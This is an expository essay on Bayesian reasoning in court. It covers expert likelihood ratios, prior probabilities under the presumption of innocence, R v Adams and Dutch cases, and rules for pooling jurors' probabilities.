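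The choice of test cases causes a deeper problem. The fingerprint study covers prints of varying quality, and the print in the case may be badly smudged. Suppose one juror uses the whole table and gets a ratio of 358. Another thinks only tests on smudged prints are relevant, and finds that examiners reported an identification for 40 of 200 such pairs from the same finger and 3 of 200 from different fingers. That juror's ratio is 41/4, or about 10. Narrowing the selection makes the tests more like the case but leaves fewer of them, and the rules of probability do not determine where to stop. Jurors must also decide whose record to use. Lund and Iyer's juror treats the study's results as the examiner's own, but they come from many examiners, and the examiner in this case may be better or worse than the rest.

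Lund and Iyer agree that this judgement is personal. They want experts to release a spreadsheet with a row for each test, giving its conditions and result, so that each side can point to the rows it thinks relevant. This would show jurors what they are disagreeing about but would not give them a single ratio, so validation data cannot remove the personal element from a likelihood ratio. The data would still let jurors consider which tests resemble this case, which many can at least discuss, instead of a question few can answer, such as how to model refractive indices.

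A layperson may also have good reason to defer to an expert without seeing any data. Most people take medicines without reading the trials, because they believe that someone competent has. A juror might similarly trust a laboratory because other scientists inspect it and the defence could have called its own expert. If she believes that the expert's reports are reliable in the sense above, she may coherently treat a reported 500 as 500. Lund and Iyer say that Bayesian reasoning does not support deferring to an expert, which is true of someone who adopts the expert's number automatically but not of this juror.

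Coherence does not require jurors to be as sceptical as those in Lund and Iyer's examples, either. The jurors' starting ratios of 2 and 4 come from treating a wide range of error rates as equally credible, and Lund and Iyer describe such choices as placeholders. They acknowledge that Bayes' rule would even allow an expert's accent or clothing to affect a juror. To exclude this, they also require scientific reasoning, in which a recipient starts out sceptical and weighs an opinion according to data on performance. A court could sensibly ask that of jurors, but it would be asking for more than the rules of probability require.

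The case for deferring to the expert is weakest when the reported ratio is enormous. A juror who takes "one billion" at face value must believe that the expert would report that ratio a billion times less often if H2 were true than if H1 were true, even allowing for mix-ups in the laboratory. No series of tests is long enough to show this. The juror may have excellent reasons to trust the genetics behind a DNA match, but those reasons don't support the belief that laboratory staff make mistakes less than once in a billion cases.

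## Whose prior probability a court uses

A juror who fully trusts an expert's likelihood ratio still needs prior odds to multiply it by. In paternity disputes, laboratories have often supplied the prior odds too. They calculate a likelihood ratio, called the paternity index, from the genetic types of the mother, the child and the alleged father. The index is the probability of those genetic types if the alleged father is the true father, divided by their probability if a random man is. Many laboratories then convert the index into a "probability of paternity" by assuming a prior probability of 0.5.

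A prior of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 gives a posterior probability of 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. With the same evidence, someone who gave the man a 1% prior probability of being the father would start from odds of 1 to 99 and end at odds of about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

The prior of 0.5 takes no account of whether the man lived with the mother or was abroad at the time, although it looks neutral. It isn't really the laboratory's opinion either, because the same method can produce results that nobody could coherently believe together. If a laboratory tests two brothers and finds a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for each, the method gives each brother a 99.9% probability of being the father of the same child.

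American courts have responded differently. In a civil case, *Plemel v. Walter* (1987), the Oregon Supreme Court wanted the expert to show results for a range of priors instead of 0.5 alone, which left the choice to the jurors. In *State v. Skipper* (1994), a prosecution for sexual assault, the expert had turned a paternity index of 3,496 into a probability of 99.97%. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have admitted this figure. It thought that any positive prior, even one the jurors chose themselves, conflicted with the presumption of innocence. It added that if the presumption meant a prior of zero, the probability of paternity would always be zero.

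The arithmetic is right, but the argument would rule out every conviction, because no evidence could persuade a juror whose prior was zero. The court's better objection to the 99.97% was that half of the calculation rested on an assumption no juror had made.

### The numbers in *R v Adams*

The best-known attempt to have jurors use Bayes' rule took place in England in the 1990s. *Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (Aitken and Taroni, 2008) describes the case. Denis Adams was charged with rape. He lived locally, and his DNA matched semen from the victim. But the victim failed to pick him out at an identity parade, her description of the attacker was hard to reconcile with his appearance, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi that the prosecution did not challenge.

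The defence had the jury instructed in Bayes' rule and offered illustrative figures for everything:

- Prior odds of 200,000 to 1 against guilt.
- A probability of 0.1 for the victim's evidence if Adams was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent, a likelihood ratio of 1/9.
- A probability of 0.25 for the alibi if he was guilty and 0.5 if he was innocent, a likelihood ratio of 1/2.

Without the DNA, the odds on guilt are 1/200,000 × 1/9 × 1/2, or 1 to 3.6 million. The prosecution put the probability that an unrelated man would match at 1 in 200 million. The defence argued that 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million could be more appropriate.

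| Match probability | Final odds on guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 56 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 5.6 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.56 | 36% |

A juror who disagreed with any of the other figures would get different answers. For example, one who thought the girlfriend would have said the same thing whether or not the defendant was guilty would double all three odds.

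The jury convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal allowed his first appeal in 1996 and ordered a retrial, but it condemned the use of Bayes' rule. It said that this trespassed on an area "peculiarly and exclusively within the province of the jury", and that jurors reach a conclusion by applying their common sense together, not a formula. The complaint about trespassing concerns who assigns the numbers, since an expert in statistics has no special knowledge of, for example, how often a guilty man's former girlfriend gives him an alibi.

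The retrial largely met that complaint. Experts for both sides helped to prepare a questionnaire on which jurors could enter their own figures. The jury convicted again, and this time the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal, but it condemned the method even more strongly, as "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". It held that, unless a case had special features, experts should not lead jurors to put numbers on non-scientific evidence. The court did not dispute Bayes' rule as mathematics, but it thought that jurors would misapply the rule even with numbers of their own.

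Aitken and Taroni consider this defensive and want lawyers and courts to learn the basics of probability. The judges were probably right that many jurors would struggle with the questionnaire. But common sense is a poor guide to weighing a one-in-2-million match against a failed identification. Many people would be surprised that the defence's figures leave guilt less likely than not.

A judge who sits without a jury can assign all the probabilities personally. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) describe two real cases, *Re D* and *Re L*, in which the judge put a probability on each of three competing explanations. Hunt and Mostyn see little risk in letting judges use the laws of probability, especially to help explain a decision.

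### Four readings of the presumption of innocence

A court could prevent jurors' different priors from producing inconsistent verdicts by making every juror start from the same prior, and the presumption of innocence is the obvious source for it. *Skipper* suggested zero. Writers have proposed at least three other values.

Aitken and Taroni suggest, as a simplification, that everyone in the relevant population is equally likely to be guilty before any evidence is considered. With 1,000 people, the prior odds of the defendant's guilt are 1 to 999. Mortera and Dawid also take the presumption of innocence to mean that nothing yet distinguishes the defendant from any other potential suspect, as in their island case.

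In most cases somebody must decide who belongs to the population of possible culprits. Aitken and Taroni discuss the murder of an English tourist in Hamilton, New Zealand, in 1992. A witness saw a man of Māori appearance running away. If the defendant admits being that man but denies the murder, the murderer could be of any ethnicity. If he says the witness picked out the wrong man, there is still reason to think the murderer was Māori. Aitken and Taroni use the example to choose a population for DNA frequencies, but the number of possible culprits changes in the same way. A prior based on that number would depend on what the defence argued and on how far each juror believed the witness.

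Even when the population of possible culprits is known, the prior depends on the proposition being considered. In an example from Mortera and Dawid, two culprits each leave a DNA trace, one on a pillow and one on a sheet, and the defendant matches the trace on the pillow. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would match and there are 10,000 possible culprits. For the proposition that the defendant left the trace on the pillow, the prior is 1 in 10,000 and the likelihood ratio is 1,000. For the proposition that he was one of the two culprits, the prior is 2 in 10,000 and the likelihood ratio is 500. The posterior odds are about 0.1 in both cases. But if the expert reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and the juror applies it to a prior of 2 in 10,000, the posterior odds are about 0.2, twice what they should be.

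According to Günther's *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (2026), the American judge Richard Posner read the presumption of innocence as a prior probability of guilt of one half. The legal scholar Richard Friedman replied in *A Presumption of Innocence, Not of Even Odds*, and Günther sides with him. A juror who thinks, before hearing any evidence, that a defendant is as likely to be guilty as not hardly seems to be presuming innocence.

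**One minus the standard of proof.** Günther's own proposal begins with the costs of mistakes. Let a wrongful acquittal cost 1 and a wrongful conviction cost s, which grows with the severity of the punishment. If p is the probability of guilt, convicting has an expected cost of (1 − p)s and acquitting has an expected cost of p. A judge who wants the lower cost should therefore convict only if

$$p > \frac{s}{s+1}$$

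Günther calls this threshold θ and sets the prior at 1 − θ. The prior odds are then 1/s and the posterior odds must exceed s, so the evidence as a whole needs a likelihood ratio above s². For murder, he counts every three years of a 30-year sentence as one unit, so s is 10. The threshold is 0.91, the prior is 0.09, and the likelihood ratio must be above 100. For the theft of expensive headphones, s is about 1.35, which gives a threshold of 0.57, a prior of 0.43, and a required ratio above 1.83.

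Günther says that these figures only illustrate the method, and leaves the right scale for severity to future research. But the prior takes no account of how many other people could have committed the crime, which is a serious problem. If half of all possible thieves are women, reliable testimony that the thief was a woman has a ratio of 2 against any particular woman. On these figures, this would be enough to convict whichever woman the police had charged. A stricter scale would reduce the problem but not remove it.

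The choice between these readings matters a great deal. The table below applies each of them to the evidence in *Adams*, using a match probability of 1 in 2 million. The DNA, the victim's evidence and the alibi together have a likelihood ratio of about 111,000.

| Reading of the presumption | Prior odds | Final odds | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One over the population | 1 to 200,000 | 0.56 | 36% |
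| One minus a threshold of 10/11 | 1 to 10 | 11,000 | 99.99% |
| Even odds | 1 to 1 | 111,000 | 99.999% |

Günther argues that without a fixed prior, verdicts would be arbitrary. In his example, a judge thinks the evidence has a probability of 0.7 if the defendant is guilty and 0.1 overall, and convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.9 given the evidence. A prior of 0.13 raises the probability of guilt to 0.91, but a prior of 0.12 raises it to only 0.84, so a tiny difference in the prior changes the verdict. But because the example keeps the overall probability of the evidence at 0.1, changing the prior also changes the likelihood ratio, from about 68 to about 38. If the ratio stays at 68, a prior of 0.12 gives 0.902 and the judge still convicts. Priors can decide close cases, but less easily than the example suggests.

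It is also unclear whose belief a compulsory prior would express. If prosecutors charged ten people separately with the same theft by a single thief, Günther's rule would give each a prior of 0.43, and the ten priors would add up to 4.3. No judge could believe all ten at once, just as nobody could believe the laboratory's figures for the two brothers. Nobody thinks a person is more likely to have taken the headphones because the maximum sentence is short, either. The prior would be a rule for calculation, adopted by a legislature or court.

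A legal system might still want such a rule, since it would treat defendants alike. The population prior comes closest to something a person could believe, and an objectivist might say that the absence of evidence supports it. But the final figure would then be the probability of guilt assigned by an imaginary person who held the official prior. A juror with a different prior would need a reason to act on that figure.

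### Experts who supplied every number

Dutch courts have had to decide whether an expert may calculate the probability of guilt for a whole case. Henry Prakken, who works on law and artificial intelligence, writes in *Argument schemes for discussing Bayesian modellings of complex criminal cases* that Frans Alkemade, a climate physicist engaged by the prosecution, made such calculations in two reports. Courts appointed Prakken to assess them.

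Courts convicted the Breda Six, three young men and three young women, of killing a woman in her son's restaurant in 1993, mainly because the three women had confessed. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2012 because it doubted the confessions. In an 80-page report for the new trial, Alkemade estimated a probability of 99.7% or more that at least one of the six was involved.

One of his inputs concerned two of the women, who worked in a snack bar next door to the restaurant. Alkemade put the probability of this coincidence at 1 in 500 if all six were innocent. He put it at 1 if his hypothesis of guilt was true, because one or more of the women would then have lured the victim to the restaurant. Prakken objected that someone who worked elsewhere could have lured her, and that the two women might be innocent even if others among the six were guilty. The result depended heavily on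 this estimate. A probability of 99.7% means odds of about 332 to 1. Someone who accepted all the other figures but thought the coincidence was not evidence either way would divide those odds by 500, which leaves a probability of about 40%.

In 2015 the Court of Appeal in The Hague accepted Alkemade as an expert but disregarded the conclusions, because it thought the method too unreliable for such a complex case. It convicted all six again on other grounds. Alkemade's findings did not always favour the prosecution. Probability and Law's *The use of Bayes in Netherlands appeal* (2015) mentions an earlier drug-trafficking case in which a report by Alkemade, commissioned by the prosecution, concluded that there was too little evidence to convict.

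The other report concerned a series of small fires in 2013 in Oosterland, a town of 2,400 people. Alkemade put the probability that the defendant was involved in a substantial number of them at at least 99.8%. Prakken and Meester (2017) explain in *Bayesiaanse analyses van complexe strafzaken door deskundigen* that Alkemade's prior took into account that the police suspected one of two men of other arsons and that a court had convicted the other man of some.

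He then gave the friendship between the two men a likelihood ratio of 200. He reasoned that a man like the defendant could have found a best friend among about 200 people in the town, so the probability that an innocent pair would be best friends was 1 in 200. But the prior was already based on the fact that both men had been linked to arson. Men with that in common are more likely to be friends even if neither set these fires, so the ratio should have been lower.

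Prakken and Meester conclude that most of Alkemade's estimates were purely personal and worth no more than anybody else's. An expert in Bayes' rule knows how to calculate with probabilities, but that expertise does not provide the probabilities themselves. Alkemade admitted he had no expertise in the kinds of evidence involved, and said his report was valuable because it showed the court which questions it had to answer. In 2016 the appeal court convicted the defendant of seven fires, acquitted him of nine, and set Alkemade's report aside in view of Prakken's criticism.

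The defence has tried the same approach in another case, where the philosopher Ton Derksen calculated that the defendant was probably innocent. A district court set the calculation aside in 2016, saying that it selected and weighed the evidence differently and that the final question was for the judge. Stevens and Meester agree with the court that the expert was taking over the judge's role and that a Bayesian analysis might help a judge. The appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch also rejected Derksen's reports in 2018, partly because a prior probability "can only be estimated subjectively".

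### Priors from the bench

Mackor (2025) reviews these rulings in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* and argues that the courts reached the right result for the wrong reason. They called the method unreliable, and the 2018 judgment claimed that it assumes all the evidence is independent, which is true only of a simplified version. Yet the same courts accept likelihood ratios for individual pieces of forensic evidence, as the 's-Hertogenbosch court made clear in 2020. In Mackor's view, the problem was that an expert had chosen the hypotheses, the evidence and the probabilities, and so had taken over the judge's job.

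The Netherlands Forensic Institute reports likelihood ratios to Dutch courts but leaves prior probabilities to the judge because, as one of its experts told an appeal court, it never has all the information in a case.

Mackor would therefore let judges build the model themselves. They would first reach a provisional view in the usual way, then check it in private with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the hypotheses and the evidence depend on one another. A forensic adviser employed by the court could help. The judges could enter ranges instead of exact numbers and see how much the result changes. The statistician Marjan Sjerps favours an even rougher check, which Dutch lawyers call "Bayes on a beer mat".

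Mackor worries, however, that criminal courts usually lack statistics on which to base a prior. Bozza and colleagues replied in 2026 that this is not a real problem. On their subjectivist view, the judge can assign a prior without frequency data, and only the judge sees the whole case. They give the example of a burglary where the police find DNA. If the police caught the suspect 500 metres away soon afterwards and he has no alibi, the judge might assign a prior of 1/100. If a national database search produced his name and nothing else connects him to the city, the prior might be one divided by the size of some relevant population. With a likelihood ratio of one million, the odds come to about 10,000 to 1 for the nearby suspect, and about even for the database suspect if that population is a million.

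This clearly answers whose prior it is, but Bozza and colleagues also want the judge to multiply that prior by the expert's likelihood ratio. That is the hybrid equation, so the judge still needs a reason to adopt the expert's ratio. The judge must also not count the missing alibi again later, because it was already used to reach 1/100.

Bozza and colleagues call the practice of trying a range of priors sensitivity analysis. They say that if the decision changes with the prior, this casts doubt on the strength of the case. In *Adams*, suppose a juror accepts the match probability of 1 in 20 million and would convict at odds of guilt of 10 to 1 or more. The evidence then has a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.1 million, so the juror should convict only if their prior odds are at least about 1 to 111,000. The juror only needs to judge whether their prior odds are above or below that threshold.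 The defence's figure of 1 to 200,000 is below it, though not by much, so a juror who adopted that figure would acquit.

Someone must still decide which priors are worth trying. A judge who tries only priors between 1/10 and 1/100 may find that the verdict stays the same, while an appeal court that thinks 1/100,000 reasonable may find that it changes. Prakken and Meester add that varying the numbers helps little if the choice of hypotheses and evidence is in doubt, since two analysts may draw quite different networks for the same case. In the Breda case, for instance, trying different priors would not have corrected a hypothesis that failed to distinguish between the six defendants.

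In *What Goes Around Comes Around*, Spaić (2026) thinks Mackor's objection to experts applies equally to judges. If the choices that go into a model are too contestable for an expert to make, they are no less contestable when a judge makes them, often with less technical skill. Spaić also asks whether the network's result or the judge's first view should prevail if the two differ.

A judge who never draws a network also decides which evidence matters and how suspicious the defendant looked at the outset, so the objection is weaker than it looks. The law gives those decisions to the judge, even if they are contestable. Neither answer has to prevail automatically. The judge has found an inconsistency, as did the juror whose four opinions about the identity parade conflicted, and must work out which opinion to give up.

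Spaić's point about the forensic adviser is harder to answer. An adviser who helps build the network may also suggest the priors, and judges who find the method difficult may simply accept them. Alkemade's figures were at least in a report that Prakken could read and criticise, but the defence would never see a number an adviser proposed in the judges' private deliberations.

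## Whether a jury can have a single probability

A judge who sits alone is one person, so it makes sense to ask for that judge's probability of guilt. The members of a jury may each have a different probability, although legal writers also speak of "the jury's probability".

Lindley wanted juries to announce a probability. Under the proposal he made in 2000, a jury would no longer find a defendant guilty or not guilty. It would state its odds or probability of guilt, and the judge would then choose the sentence with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, here from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If p is the probability of guilt, the expected utility of a sentence d is

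$$p \times u(d, \text{guilty}) + (1-p) \times u(d, \text{innocent})$$

Lindley wanted the utilities to reflect society's view of how well each sentence suits a guilty person and how bad it is to punish an innocent one. He had already discussed this method of sentencing in an earlier article, *Subjective Probability, Decision Analysis and Their Legal Consequences* (1991). Some invented utilities show how it would work:

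| Sentence | Utility if guilty | Utility if innocent | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.40 | 1 | below 0.55 |
| Two years in prison | 0.85 | 0.45 | between 0.55 and 0.75 |
| Ten years in prison | 1 | 0 | above 0.75 |

On these figures, a defendant whom the jury thought 60% likely to be guilty would go to prison for two years. In *Should Juries Deliberate?*, the philosopher Brian Hedden sees advantages in sentences that vary with the jury's confidence, but says that perhaps the main worry about such sentences is that they punish people on low probabilities. Society could reduce the problem by assigning a much lower utility to any imprisonment of an innocent person.

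The formula uses the jury's probability and society's utilities, and the judge makes the choice. Like the hybrid equation, it combines numbers that belong to different people, but the theory behind it shows how one person should combine their own beliefs with their own values. Lindley admitted in the same paper that the theory does not cover several decision-makers without a common purpose, and called this "an important limitation".

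### Two pooling rules

A pooling rule is a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one. Suppose a sceptical juror gives guilt a probability of 0.1, an undecided juror gives it 0.5, and both then accept a likelihood ratio of 10 for a new piece of evidence. The sceptical juror's odds of guilt rise from 1/9 to 10/9, and the undecided juror's from 1 to 10.

The simplest rule is to average the probabilities. The geometric rule multiplies the two jurors' odds and takes the square root.

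| | Sceptical juror | Undecided juror | Average | Geometric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| After the evidence | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Pooled first, then updated | | | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The jurors get 0.72 if they update and then average, but 0.81 if they average first and then apply the likelihood ratio to 0.30. With the utilities above, this order determines whether the defendant serves two years or ten. The geometric rule gives 0.77 in either order, because multiplying both jurors' odds by 10 also multiplies their geometric mean by 10.

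The two averages differ because updating the pooled number changes how much each juror counts. Suppose the evidence had a probability of 0.5 if the defendant was guilty and 0.05 if not. Before hearing it, the sceptical juror should have given it a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, and the undecided juror 0.275. Applying Bayes' rule to the average gives the same result as averaging the jurors' final probabilities with weights proportional to those two figures, which are 26% and 74%. The undecided juror gets more weight because he or she predicted the evidence better, though neither juror agreed to this weighting.

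Hedden, who suggests averaging as one way for juries to decide without deliberating, knows about this conflict with Bayes' rule but does not think it matters much for juries. A jury exists briefly and usually makes one decision, so nobody can exploit it with a series of bets. If the jurors report their probabilities only once, at the end of the trial, the order of averaging and updating is also fixed. But the problem could return on appeal. If a jury had recorded an average of 0.30 and new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 emerged, an appeal court that updated the recorded number would get 0.81. The jurors would have averaged 0.72 if they had heard the new evidence at trial.

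Averaging does guarantee some accuracy. Under de Finetti's squared penalty, the penalty for the average of two probabilities is never larger than the mean of their separate penalties. If the defendant is guilty, the two jurors' final probabilities receive penalties of 0.224 and 0.008, a mean of 0.116, while their average of 0.72 receives 0.080. If the defendant is innocent, the mean penalty is 0.552 and the penalty for the average is 0.515. In both cases the average's penalty is lower by about 0.037, the variance of the two reports. The average can still receive a larger penalty than the more accurate juror.

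### What each rule gives up

The geometric rule can depend on how finely the jurors divide up the possibilities. Suppose two jurors consider three suspects:

| | Defendant | Defendant's brother | A stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One juror | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Another juror | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Square root of the product | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Both jurors give the defendant's guilt a probability of 0.5, but the geometric rule gives 0.56. The rule would have given 0.5 if they had listed only "the defendant" and "somebody else". Averaging gives 0.5 with either list. The geometric rule also gives every juror a veto, since the pooled probability is zero if any one juror's probability is zero.

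Averaging jurors' probabilities can make two events look related when every juror thinks they are unrelated. Suppose two jurors agree that a mistake by the neighbour would have nothing to do with a mix-up of samples at the laboratory. One gives each mistake a probability of 0.1, and so gives both together 0.01. The other gives each 0.5, and both together 0.25. The averages are 0.3 for each mistake and 0.13 for both. On these figures, learning that the neighbour was mistaken raises the probability of a laboratory mix-up from 0.3 to 0.13/0.3, or about 0.43, so the jury would treat one mistake as evidence of the other. The geometric rule avoids this if the jurors apply it to the four possible combinations (both mistakes, only the neighbour's, only the laboratory's, or neither).

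Both rules also need weights. Giving the sceptical juror three-quarters of the weight lowers the average from 0.72 to 0.62, and giving the undecided juror that weight raises it to 0.81. Equal weights, which seem democratic, give a juror who did not follow the DNA evidence as much influence as one who did. Hedden mentions that a court could base the weights on jurors' scores on test questions or on their ratings of one another.

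Carl Wagner and Keith Lehrer developed a method for deriving a consensus from people's ratings of one another. Suppose the sceptical juror, now at 0.53, gives 80% of the weight to their own opinion and 20% to the other juror's. The undecided juror, now at 0.91, gives 60% to their own and 40% to the sceptic's. After one round of averaging, they are at 0.60 and 0.76. If they keep averaging with the same weights, both approach 0.65. Hedden doubts that people have to revise their beliefs this way and that jurors can judge one another's reliability. He adds that the result is harder to call a consensus if the court imposes the weights.

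Upco, the rule the two doctors used to multiply their odds, would be dangerous in a jury room because it would count the same testimony once for each juror. If twelve jurors each reached odds of 2 to 1, their joint odds would be 4,096 to 1.

### Bets against a group

A pooling rule produces a number even if no member of the group holds it as a degree of belief. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued in 1991 that a social group can have a probability in a stronger sense, when its members share a degree of belief because they have reached a consensus. He called this an intersubjective probability.

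His argument extends to a group the bets that reveal incoherence in one person. Suppose one member of a group gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. A trader sells the more confident member a ticket for 0.9 that pays 1 if the event happens, and buys an identical ticket from the other member for 0.3. The payments on the tickets cancel, so the trader gains 0.6 and the pair lose 0.6 whatever happens. Neither member alone is certain to lose. If the event happens, for example, the more confident member gains 0.1 and the other loses 0.7.

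Two strangers have no reason to care about their combined losses, but a married couple might. The philosopher David Christensen imagined giving rain a probability of 25% while his wife gave it 50%, so that a bookmaker could bet with both and be sure of winning a dollar. He thought it absurd to conclude that spouses must agree about the weather. Darrell Rowbottom replied that he talks to his wife before investing their shared money so that they don't work against each other.

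Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, argue that members of a group have reason to agree when they share a goal and can coordinate. In their version of Christensen's example, a couple shops for dinner. One expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while the other expects rain and buys ingredients for a roast. The couple wastes money whatever the weather, and could have avoided this by talking. Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, repairs Gillies's argument and concludes that its norms apply to fewer groups than Gillies intended.

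The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should we agree?*, gives a version of the argument that uses accuracy instead of bets. With the squared penalty, members at 0.9 and 0.3 have a total penalty of 0.50 if the event happens and 0.90 if it does not. If both moved to the same number, anywhere between 0.50 and 0.67, their total would be lower in either case. In a sequel, Pettigrew argues that one losing set of bets is not enough to condemn a group, because its members' opinions might serve them well in other decisions. He instead counts the payoffs from all the decisions the members might face, weighting each decision by how likely it is. Under natural assumptions about those decisions, a group that disagrees could again do better by agreeing.

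These arguments give a group a reason to agree on a probability, but they don't determine which one. If two members hold probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, averaging gives 0.60 and the geometric rule gives 0.66, and adopting either would reduce the total penalty.

### Whether jurors are such a group

Jurors meet Easwaran and Stern's conditions better than most strangers do, since they can talk to each other and presumably most of them want a correct verdict. But the bets and the shopping trip cause losses because two people act separately on their own probabilities. Jurors can't do this because the jury returns one verdict. A juror whose probability of guilt is 0.9 can't convict the defendant while a juror whose probability is 0.3 acquits him. A rule for reaching the verdict is therefore enough to coordinate them.

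Easwaran and Stern consider a similar objection, that two politicians who want to help their party could agree on a plan without agreeing on odds. They reply that the politicians need shared odds to guide them because they don't know what choices each will face later. Jurors know what they have to decide before they retire, so this reply is much weaker in their case.

A group could also agree on odds without sharing a belief. In *Group level interpretations of probability*, Rowbottom treats a group's probability as a betting rate on which its members agree. A jury might then announce 0.7 even if no juror personally believed 0.7. The number would belong to the jury as an institution, much as a company can have an official sales forecast. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on hats*, give a reason to distinguish such numbers from beliefs. They examine a puzzle in which people with the same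 priors and goals seem open to a sure loss. They find that the argument for this loss fails because it treats degrees of belief as betting rates, and so ignores strategic reasons to bet at other odds.

Courts do not ask jurors for a shared belief. Hedden quotes the model instructions for one group of US federal courts, which tell jurors to listen to each other but add that "each of you must decide the case for yourself". Jurors can disagree privately even when their verdict is unanimous. Hedden reports a study by Waters and Hans of about 3,500 jurors in four large American cities, where verdicts had to be unanimous. In 38% of the juries, at least one juror would privately have voted against the overall verdict, and in 54% at least one disagreed with some part of the final vote.

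### Aumann's agreement theorem

Discussion might still bring the jurors' probabilities together. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

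For example, suppose one of nine employees, numbered 1 to 9, has stolen some money. Employees 3 and 4 are brothers. A guard and a clerk both start out thinking all nine are equally likely to be the thief. The guard then learns that the thief is one of employees 1 to 3, who work on the same floor, and the clerk learns that the thief is one of employees 1 to 4, who work the same shift. The guard now gives a probability of 1/3 that the thief is one of the brothers, and the clerk gives 1/2.

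They tell each other only these probabilities, not what they have learned. Both know that employees 4 to 6 work on another floor and 7 to 9 on a third, and that the other two shifts are employees 5 to 8 and employee 9 alone. The clerk learns nothing new from the guard's first "1/3", because the guard would have said the same about either floor where a brother works. On hearing "1/2", the guard realises that the thief is one of employees 1 to 4. This leaves the guard at 1/3. If the guard had instead learned that the thief worked on the floor with employees 4 to 6, the guard would now be certain that it was employee 4. So when the guard repeats "1/3", the clerk can rule out employee 4 and also moves to 1/3, which brings them into agreement.

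To prove the theorem, let S be the set of possibilities that remain once both opinions are common knowledge. The guard's information divides S into parts, and the guard would state the same probability for the event in each part, so the event must have that same probability given S. The same is true of the clerk. Since they had the same prior, the event has only one probability given S, so their opinions must be equal.

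Jurors may not meet either condition. The sceptical and undecided jurors accepted the same likelihood ratio but ended at 0.53 and 0.91 because their priors differed. Hearing each other's numbers would give them no reason to change their own. An objectivist would expect enough honest discussion to remove the difference in their priors, but jurors have formed their views of, say, police witnesses over a lifetime and can hardly explain all the experience behind them in an afternoon.

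Jurors also usually tell each other how they would vote rather than their exact probabilities, and a vote carries less information. Hedden describes an experiment by Anderson and Holt with an urn that held either two red balls and one white or two white and one red. Each person privately drew a ball, put it back, and announced a guess about the urn. If the first two people guess "mostly red", a third who draws a white ball should still guess "mostly red", because the first two draws give odds of 4 to 1 and the white ball only halves them to 2 to 1. Everyone afterwards should also guess "mostly red", whatever they draw, so a whole room can agree on the basis of just two draws. If people had announced their odds instead, those who followed could have taken the third person's white ball into account.

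Hedden points out that jurors have little private evidence of this kind, apart from what each remembers of the trial. He suggests they could use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each juror would state a probability anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers, and then state a probability again. Jurors would learn more about one another's opinions this way than from a show of hands. Several studies found the Delphi method more accurate than open discussion, though it did poorly in at least one. Jurors with different priors could still end with different probabilities.

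### Groups that differ in beliefs and values

Jurors may also disagree about how bad different mistakes would be. In Günther's terms, a juror should convict only if the odds of guilt are above s, where s is how many times worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. A cautious juror with s = 9 who gives guilt a probability of 0.95 (odds of 19) would convict, and so would a severe juror with s = 1 who gives it a probability of 0.6 (odds of 1.5).

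Averaging the two jurors' probabilities gives 0.775, or odds of about 3.4, and averaging their values of s gives 5. The odds are below 5, so the "average juror" would acquit a defendant whom both real jurors would convict.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that other rules cannot solve this problem in general. They considered methods that pool members' beliefs and values separately and then maximise expected utility. If such a method must also keep any belief that all members share and never choose an option when everyone prefers another, the group's beliefs must always be those of one particular member.

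A jury that chooses only between conviction and acquittal can avoid this result. If the two jurors take the geometric mean of their odds and of their values of s, they get about 5.3 and 3, so the jury convicts. With this method, the jury also convicts whenever every juror's odds are above that juror's s. But Hylland and Zeckhauser's result concerns a method that must work for every set of options, and Lindley's proposal would give the judge a range of sentences.

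In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish dropped the requirement to pool beliefs and values separately. They found that when two people differ in both, the only coherent sets of preferences that respect every strict preference the two share are the two people's own, so no coherent compromise exists between them. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), they allowed the value of a prize to depend on what turns out to be true, and found that a compromise is still possible only under very restrictive conditions.

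Lindley's proposal largely avoids these results by taking the utilities from society. If everyone uses the same utilities and prefers one sentence to another, the averaged probability will lead to the same preference. But the members of society disagree about punishment too, so the same problem arises in choosing society's utilities. A legislature could fix them by majority vote, but many citizens and jurors would not share that official standard.

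### Voting on a verdict

Jurors can reach a verdict without a joint probability if each votes by comparing their own probability with the standard of proof. *The Criminal Jury, Moral Judgments, and Political Representation* argues that this is also the best way to understand their job, and that jurors serve most effectively when they apply the legal standard as individuals instead of trying to represent the community.

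A vote doesn't show how far each juror is from the threshold for conviction. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, seven jurors are at 0.99 and five are at 0.80. Their average is 0.91, which would be enough to convict, but the vote is 7 to 5. If eleven jurors are at 0.92 and one is at 0.30, the average is 0.87, which is below the threshold, but eleven of the twelve vote to convict.

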